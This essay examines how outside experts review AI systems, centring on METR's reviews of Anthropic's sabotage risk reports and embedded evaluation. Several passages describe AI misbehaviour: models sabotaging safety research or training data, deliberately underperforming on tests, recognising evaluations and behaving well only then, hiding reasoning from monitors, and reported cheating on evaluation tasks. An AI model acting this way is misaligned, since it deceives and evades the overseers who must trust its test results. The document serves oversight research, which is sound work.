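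Evidence from real use can also overturn a reasonable expectation. If a panel had reviewed the Copenhagen program after the test on recordings, it would have seen that the software was faster than dispatchers and missed fewer cardiac arrests. It might have worried about false alarms but would have had good reason to be optimistic. Only the trial showed that the alerts made no significant difference.

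By the time the Copenhagen panel arrived, however, the owners had commissioned the software, run a 16-month trial and trained their staff. The start-up wanted profit and satisfied customers, and the health service hoped to save more lives and improve its reputation. Zicari and colleagues argue that organisations that volunteer for a review are usually willing to make changes, even though the advice isn't binding. None of the three reviews measured whether earlier investment made the owners less willing to listen. This is a reasonable worry, because accepting that a finished system has no benefit also means accepting that much of the work was wasted.

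Reviewing a system twice would avoid much of this trade-off, though it would take more of the experts' time. The first panel could question the purpose and agree with the owners on what result would justify using the system. The second could check whether the system had achieved that result. The Copenhagen panel asked how much improvement a program should deliver before a health service adopts it, but the service had already adopted this one. If the owners had settled the question before the trial, they could have compared their answer with the results after the trial ended in January 2020. They would have had until the autumn to decide whether to put the program into regular use.

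## How do outside experts review an AI company's own risk assessment?

The experts in Copenhagen and Brescia worked out for themselves what could go wrong with the systems they reviewed. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, employees do this first and write a risk report, where they use evidence to make a case for how much danger the models pose. Outside experts then look for faults in the argument while the company can still change it.

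Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, commits it to writing such an argument once a model passes a threshold that none had reached by 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that the company had never prepared a complete one and knew of no example from another frontier developer, so they wrote one as practice. It mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, which was already in public use. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it.

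### Joint work on an argument

METR and Anthropic worked together on the report. METR's questions led Anthropic to look for more evidence and rewrite passages, and Anthropic's answers led METR to rewrite its review.

METR's review was not co-design of Claude. Opus 4 had finished training before the review began, and Anthropic (2025) says its later edits to the report clarified the existing situation and did not introduce new safeguards. The experts on the skin-lesion project could ask what their tool was for and who should use it, whereas METR had to judge whether Anthropic had correctly described the dangers of a model people were already using.

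METR also did not build its own case about the model's dangers, although it did so for four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Starting from the company's argument forces the company to commit to claims that others can challenge, but reviewers may overlook a danger the company left out.

### What Anthropic claimed

The pilot report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. People who deliberately misuse a model were outside its scope. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and based this on three general claims about Opus 4:

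1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic did not consider these claims sufficient on their own, so it also examined nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a model could hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or tamper with the data used to train its successors. For each of the nine, Anthropic listed the factors that made it less likely and estimated how much reassurance each factor gave.

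### The assurance checklist

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR and Anthropic worked together. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report, including the passages it planned to remove before publication. METR and Anthropic staff discussed the draft in a shared online channel. METR also received some of the data from Anthropic's earlier tests of the model, and permission to talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

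Some of the facts METR needed were known only inside the company. It therefore sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of ten assumptions on which its assessment would depend. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The assumptions included the following:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken the abilities that the tests were meant to measure.
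- The model had no unusual features that METR did not know about, such as a notepad shared by many copies.
- Training had not rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look acceptable, or penalised it for writing about deception.
- At no point in training had anyone seen the model deliberately do badly on a test.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

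A company's written confirmation that it has left out nothing essential is useful because a company can mislead reviewers by omission, without making a false statement. After confirming this, the company can no longer treat an omission as the reviewers' oversight. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's own employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew better a chance to object. The answers are not public.

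### Written questions and one interview

METR then asked for more detail on five subjects. One was how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of the automated programs that monitor its models. Another was a "deceptive AI" character that early versions of Opus 4 had sometimes played. Anthropic thought the model had probably picked it up from published transcripts of the company's research on deception. METR asked what Anthropic had done about this and whether it had worked, and Anthropic provided evidence.

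A third question was how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, after allowing for improvements in training methods. Anthropic had argued that the models were similar enough that its experience with Sonnet 3.7 was informative about Opus 4. It gave METR an estimate and later some of the method behind it, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

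METR also asked whether any employee had raised a concern about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The most productive question was about the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Staff can read this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing down harmful thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out without changing what it does. In the checklist, Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind during training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

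Anthropic blames "internal miscommunications" that came to light only because of METR's questions. It says the work with METR sped up some changes in its practices, and that it had moved away from this kind of pressure in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. This is the closest the review came to influencing the design of a product. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an outside commentary, welcomes the episode as proof that the system works. The episode is good evidence that follow-up questions are worth asking, and it shows that a signed checklist isn't enough, because a company can give an inaccurate answer in good faith.

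As another check on the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published its review, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. The commentary presents the interview as a good answer to the worry that developers might lie about their safety testing. That seems too generous, because one employee of a large company is unlikely to know about everything on the list. Private interviews could be a good check if METR conducted more of them.

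### Grading the claims

METR graded the main claims in the report by asking whether Anthropic had presented enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it overall. This resembles the Claims, Arguments and Evidence method that Z-Inspection teams use. Separating the questions lets a reviewer accept a conclusion while rejecting some of the reasons given for it.

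METR could give a claim one of three grades for information and reasoning. "Sufficient" meant METR found at most minor issues. "Non-critical" meant it found at least one significant issue, but none that significantly affected the report's main conclusion. "Critical" meant it found an issue serious enough to make it disagree with that conclusion, and METR never used this grade. The table shows every claim in which METR found a significant issue, plus the first general claim for comparison.

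| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 contributes very little to the risk of a catastrophe | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
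| There is little risk from targeted sabotage of safety research | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |
| There is little risk from tampering with training data | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |

METR graded 16 claims in all. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two.

Many of METR's objections were about whether a fact supported the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4's abilities were limited partly because people could easily trick it into ignoring its instructions. METR replied that a model can be easy to trick and still be good at complex tasks. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people give weak models fewer opportunities to do harm. METR thought such a model might benefit from misleading researchers about the pace of progress while it waited for a better opportunity.

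On targeted sabotage and training data, METR complained that Anthropic had not explained how complex a harmful action would have to be. If Anthropic took no precautions, tampering with training data might be simple enough for existing models, and the claim that Opus 4 fails at complex tasks would then give little reassurance.

### What the counts mean

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The drop from 23 issues to 12 doesn't show that Anthropic fixed 11 of them.

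The totals could understate how much changed. Some of the 12 issues in the published review were new. If four were new, eight of the original 23 remained and 15 had disappeared. METR also raised some problems in conversation or other messages, and Anthropic dealt with some of those before they could appear in any list.

They could also overstate it. METR's later reviews show that an issue can disappear, or go from significant to minor, because the company privately supplies an explanation, even if the report stays the same. Even a real correction usually improves only the description of the model. For example, Anthropic could explain more clearly why sabotage would be difficult without making it any more difficult.

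### The main remaining disagreement

Anthropic was confident in its tests partly because it thought a model would have to plan how to deceive its testers. Opus 4 reasons through complicated problems in writing, and Anthropic's staff and automated tools had examined a great deal of this writing and found no sign of such plans.

METR accepted this argument for complicated schemes, but thought that simpler bad behaviour might not need a written plan. Training might have taught Opus 4 to recognise an artificial test and behave well in it without writing anything about the test, much as an experienced driver can slow down for a speed camera without thinking about it. METR called this "instinctual" reasoning. If Opus 4 worked like this, good test results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The training pressure on its chain of thought made this possibility more worrying.

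In about 5% of the conversations from one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4 clearly indicated in writing that it had recognised the test, and its behaviour changed little when it did. This does not resolve METR's objection, because it covers only the cases in which the model wrote about the test. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable to recognise every one of hundreds of varied scenarios. This argument is stronger, but it holds only if recognising a test is hard.

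METR still thought hidden bad behaviour of this kind was unlikely in Opus 4, given its limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models. The disagreement made METR slightly less confident in this conclusion but did not change it. Bowman and colleagues say they largely agree with both teams' reviews, though not with every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements. They published on 28 October 2025 without waiting for a consensus.

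### The company's own critics

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the same report. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by the report's lead author, Samuel Bowman, describes both reviews. The internal team had all the information the authors had. It checked their facts, reanalysed many of the results and wrote what was essentially a critique. METR did its own fact-checking and could ask many parts of the company for information. Each team disagreed with some details or framing, but both agreed that the risk was very low.

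The internal team was better placed to find a mistake in the data, because it did not have to ask permission to see them or accept an estimate it could not verify. METR had the advantage of not sharing the company's assumptions. Staff who believed there had been almost no pressure on the chain of thought had little reason to check until someone asked them to justify their answer. The internal reviewers might have found the mistake eventually, but it came to light because METR asked.

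The agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately. Both started from the same report and largely the same tests, and METR read a draft of the internal review while preparing its own. Reading the draft probably helped METR find weak points, but it also made METR's conclusions less independent of the internal team's.

### March 2026: two versions of a review

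Anthropic's next sabotage report was about Claude Opus 4.6. The company published it on 10 February 2026, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its test results. METR began its official review the next day, so this time the company's argument was public for weeks before the criticism was.

METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then published two reviews, one of the February text and one of the March text.

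METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February text, rated Anthropic's claims lower than METR had in 2025. METR agreed with 9 of 15 claims, mostly agreed with 5 and was uncertain about one, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. The main disagreement in 2025 had been a version of this one, and METR now had more reason to press it because Opus 4.6 had cheated on some of METR's own tasks and other researchers had found deceptive behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do.

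After Anthropic's revisions, the number of significant issues fell from eight to six, and minor ones from 15 to nine. One of the two significant issues that METR removed was that Anthropic had concentrated on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for succeeding at tasks. METR objected that such goals could also arise earlier in training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. The other removed issue was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR wanted statements that a test could disprove.

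In its review of the revised text, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. It kept its two main objections and its overall verdict, agreeing that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

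METR also began to label issues that private correspondence had resolved or reduced. For example, Anthropic had used an AI to scan its reinforcement learning tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. METR at first considered Anthropic's account of this scan inadequate and counted this as a significant issue. Anthropic then supplied more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Its staff had looked at those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then downgraded the issue to minor.

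Anthropic's private answers sometimes gave METR new reasons for concern. One test measured whether a model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the test had flaws and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed flaws.

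### May 2026: a true conclusion with weak support

METR's third review examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section covered the risk that AI could take over research and development, which might speed up progress faster than people could manage. Anthropic concluded that the risk of this causing a catastrophe was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

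Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

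Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers had implied a lower risk. METR thought this could bias the results, although it found no reason to suspect strong pressure in the summaries it saw of the conversations.

METR also raised a danger that Anthropic's argument had missed. Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate research, but progress could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

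METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, as did months of public use with no credible claim that the model had largely automated any risky field of research. With only the report, METR would probably have disagreed. A survey with the same options could produce the same reassuring result for a later model that was close to replacing researchers.

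### Why the original reviews matter

The May review also has two versions. METR wrote the updated one before Anthropic had published its corrections, based on changes it expected the company to make. METR removed one minor issue because Anthropic was going to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements in the survey question. It also removed one significant issue, a mistake in the survey results.

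Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR itself had written in March that all five employees who gave higher answers changed them after Anthropic contacted them. In correspondence for the later review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) explains in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one did not directly answer.

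Someone who read only the corrected report and the updated review's main findings would see an accurate survey result and no complaint about it, and would not learn that the company had first overstated the strength of its main evidence. For both reports, METR advises people to read the original review. In the March case, METR (2026) says the original review represents its assessment of the report "as originally received".

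The original also shows what the outsiders contributed. For 2025, the public has only the totals for the earlier draft, so nobody outside the two organisations can tell which issues disappeared or why. For 2026, METR lists every issue it removed, so readers can check Anthropic's final text for the changes METR expected.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

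## What may outside experts see, and who decides what they publish?

The people who build an AI system know it best, and they also choose what outside experts see. An engineer may know that a test went badly, but an outside expert learns of it only if someone mentions it or the files include it. Even then, the expert may have promised not to publish it.

### The owners' account

Z-Inspection teams encountered a mild form of this problem when owners tried to control how the teams described the intended use of their system. Owners can do this without bad faith, because people who have spent years on a tool naturally describe the use they had in mind, and newcomers have no other description to compare it with.

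The teams therefore keep the owners' information separate from the experts' own contributions, ask for precise claims with evidence, and involve the owners early. Owners benefit too, because they learn where outsiders are likely to misunderstand them and what evidence is still missing. Both sides also settle the limits on publication before the review starts, so that the owner can't shape the rules to suit the findings.

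An owner whose claims are all precise and true can still leave out a fact that would have worried the reviewers. To find it, reviewers need to look at more than the claims.

### Levels of access

Black-box access, the most limited form, lets reviewers only send a system questions and read its answers. They can prove that a chatbot will give out a usable recipe for a poison by getting it to do so once, but proving that it won't is much harder. After a thousand refusals, they still don't know whether different wording would have worked, or whether the model recognised the test.

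In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors also need access to a model's internals. If auditors can see the numbers that make up a neural network, they can calculate which changes to a question are likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability that seemed absent appears. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information from outside the model, such as its training data and the company's own test results.

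Reviewers can also learn a lot from the text a model writes while it works. For its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR used AI to review this text. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing badly on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. Final answers alone would have been weaker evidence, because a deliberate failure can look like a genuine one. OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist made METR more confident that these results weren't misleading.

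Reviewers sometimes need data on a system's effects more than further access to its software. The Copenhagen panel never saw in detail how the emergency-call program worked, but it had data from a randomised trial. Those data showed that dispatchers did no better with the alerts, which the panel could not have learned from even complete access to the code.

| What reviewers can use | What they can establish | What may remain unknown |
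|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | That the system can do something, or fails in a particular way | Abilities that nobody managed to bring out, and the reasons for an answer |
| The model's written reasoning | Signs of cheating or deliberate failure in a test | Bad behaviour that needs no written plan |
| The model's internals | Hidden abilities and weaknesses that are hard to find by asking | How people will use the system |
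| Documents, written answers and interviews | How the company trained and tested the system, and whether its conclusions follow | Facts that nobody mentioned |
| Tools and records inside the company | Trends across unreleased systems, and answers to questions that arise along the way | Anything that the company declines to share |

These forms of access work best together. Written questions are most useful to someone who already knows what to ask, while a reviewer who works near the researchers may hear about a useful dataset in conversation.

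### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Outside experts with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic provided company equipment and a place to work. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese article that they could use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

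Akinai adds that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, but EconoTimes notes that it can require certain sensitive material to be redacted first. A veto would let the company stop the report from appearing at all, whereas readers can still see a redacted report and ask about the gaps.

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help people misuse AI, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The company hopes that deep access will let evaluators understand its systems as well as it does. Six more people could then judge the risks, but everyone else would still depend on what those six could pass on.

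Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeating a test is difficult when the data behind it are secret.

### Measuring how fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR was already well into a large study at Anthropic when the company made this announcement. METR published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI helping with the research.

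METR's assessment ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed Anthropic employees in about fifteen sessions and reviewed test scores for unreleased models and figures on staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used in training. METR also reviewed measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from its assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

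*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. These sources suited a question about the pace of progress, which depends on comparing many models over time.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. It is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

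The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

At that rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did earlier. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa explains, this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty about which models to include. Other reasonable choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

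METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, although it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have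 to wait as long for it to run.

### What the inside view added

Outsiders can study the pace of progress only from the models that companies release. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely.

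Even a date could be valuable to outside experts. METR learned when each unreleased model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place these models on the same timeline as the public ones. Outsiders normally don't know about a model that a company uses internally for months but never releases.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR did its own calculation with other numbers from the private version, and one of the company's main indicators pointed to a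 pace 1.97 times as fast as before.

The public wording was literally consistent with the central estimate, and Anthropic had some reason to stay below two because it believed the estimate was too high. However, a reader could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This is a more serious form of the Z-Inspection teams' problem, because the owner's description was accurate enough to defend but left readers with the wrong impression.

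The difference also affected METR's view of Anthropic's safety rules. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Even with deep access, METR could have individual requests turned down by Anthropic, although Brinsa notes that the company shared more than METR had expected. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through the work, which would have covered how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. The public therefore cannot learn from this assessment whether the computing power Anthropic devoted to safety kept up with its progress. The dropped check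 does not show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, because METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject.

### What Anthropic removed

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR states that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, and details of forecasts and of possible bottlenecks in Anthropic's research.

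The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in an X post quoted by Brinsa. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

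That is a serious reason, because if AI is progressing too fast for people to manage, publishing a guide to faster progress would add to the danger. A list of bottlenecks, for example, could help a competitor decide where to put its best researchers. But the same details are commercially valuable to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much would merely have helped a rival.

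METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". They can examine the test scores and argue about the 1.9, but they can't examine the evidence that METR considered more informative, so they can't tell whether they would have interpreted it differently.

According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. A reader who suspects that a shortage of computing power or data will soon slow Anthropic down therefore cannot check whether METR examined that possibility well.

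Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. The secret material therefore probably wouldn't settle the question for everyone who saw it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but considered them acceptable in return for getting the assessment at all.

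### Rules about redaction

METR's terms allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the protected information, but METR says it described all those that were important to its conclusions.

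These rules stop a company from quietly removing the support for a conclusion. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence for a finding and the company removes the best eight. If the evaluator couldn't mention this, they would have to publish a finding that looked careless or weaken it to fit the two remaining pieces. The right to mention it lets readers know that the evaluator had more evidence and roughly what kind, though they still have to decide whether to trust the evaluator's interpretation of it.

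Such rights are fairly new. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal trials under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and it asked people not to call the work an audit. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR later wrote a private report for each of the four companies participating in its Frontier Risk Report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no control over the rest of the public text.

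Older terms could still apply in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR had agreed to this review before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Under those terms, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it.

| METR's work | The company's power over publication | What happened |
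|---|---|---|
| Early trials with GPT-4 and Claude | Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it | METR had no right to disclose its findings to outsiders |
| Frontier Risk Report | Approval of non-public evidence, but no editorial control | METR wrote one public report and a private one for each company |
| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Veto over the whole review and redaction of any part | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after its feedback |
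| Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the misalignment review than over the acceleration assessment, yet it removed nothing from the review. This is probably because the reviewers had seen far less material that a competitor would want than the acceleration team had. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but a company is likely to refuse to publish much of it.

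The absence of redactions can also be misleading. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR notes that the report contained no specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, including internal tests, signs of acceleration and the employee survey. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the details. A rule that covers only redactions will miss such omissions, because a company that writes only a short summary has nothing to redact.

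Reviewers who have both the full and the redacted version of a report, as METR did in 2025, can see exactly what was withheld from the public. Reviewers who have only the redacted version can count the redactions but cannot judge what was removed.

### Secrecy among the evaluators

Companies are unlikely to share secrets with evaluators who can't keep them. METR says that, as of 17 February 2026, its confidentiality rules sort information into six levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Only the researchers on a project may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

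Some rules concern small clues. Staff shouldn't put sensitive details in the title of a calendar event, because it may appear on a screen outside a meeting room. They also shouldn't confirm that METR has no access to a particular model. If they always did so when it was true, people could infer from a refusal to answer that METR did have access. METR also warns employees about betting on public prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

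The rules also limit what METR employees may say about AI companies. Employees can make specific points that public information supports, such as that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain ability, which a listener could take as a hint about secret models. The restriction is sensible, but it means the outsiders who know most about unreleased systems have to be especially careful when debating them in public.

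Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is sceptical about how much private checking can achieve. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which gives her personal views and appeared six weeks before the assessment, argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on "opaque judgment". An auditor usually checks a clear statement by an accepted method, but AI companies seldom make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. A company may report good results on its safety tests when its training has merely taught the model to do well on them.

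If Cotra is right, a trusted evaluator with full access is not enough, because other researchers need the evidence to check whether the evaluator's methods are any good. This objection is weaker for simple facts, such as how many employees took part in a survey, because a single evaluator can confirm the number and few people would need to see the list. It is much stronger for a judgement such as METR's 80%, which depends on weighing evidence that experts interpret differently.

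More people could see the evidence without all of it being published. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see the full assessment. A second group of evaluators could study the same confidential evidence without first seeing METR's conclusions. Some details may lose their commercial value within a year or two, so a company could agree in advance to release them later. That would let researchers check METR's method, but too late for anyone deciding what to do about the models Anthropic had in October 2026.

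## Can the experts stay independent while they work with the builders?

Suppose the invented hospital starts using its triage model and, a year later, asks the same outside experts whether it is safe. They know the model better than any newcomer would, and the staff trust them enough to mention problems. But their own team proposed letting the model raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. If nurses have since become less careful because they expect the model to catch what they miss, the experts will have to report that their advice failed.

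Co-design makes it hard for experts to avoid reviewing work they helped shape, because their role is to give advice. On the skin-lesion project, the engineers planned to revise their design and then check it with the experts who had asked for the changes. METR's questions in 2025 sped up some changes in Anthropic's practices, and METR has since reviewed the company's reports on later models. An expert who keeps a distance avoids this problem but learns less and has less influence on the design.

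### What accountants and software engineers mean by independence

Accountants call this a self-review threat. Their international code of ethics defines it as the danger that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work, their own or a colleague's, when relying on it for a new task. For example, a firm might design a client's bookkeeping system and then audit the accounts the system produces. Even honest people are likely to look less hard for evidence against an idea if they thought it was good when they suggested it.

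The code lists four other threats. The best known is self-interest, where the accountant stands to gain or lose money. Advocacy means promoting the client's position, familiarity means being too close to the client to be critical, and intimidation means giving way to pressure. An expert who works without pay may have no financial interest in the result but still be reviewing their own advice or a friend's.

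Software engineering has its own version, called independent verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. IEEE 1012, a standard published by an international engineering association, distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence: the checkers did not develop the system, and they form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system is supposed to solve it.
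- Managerial independence: a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence: the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot stop an awkward investigation by cutting it.

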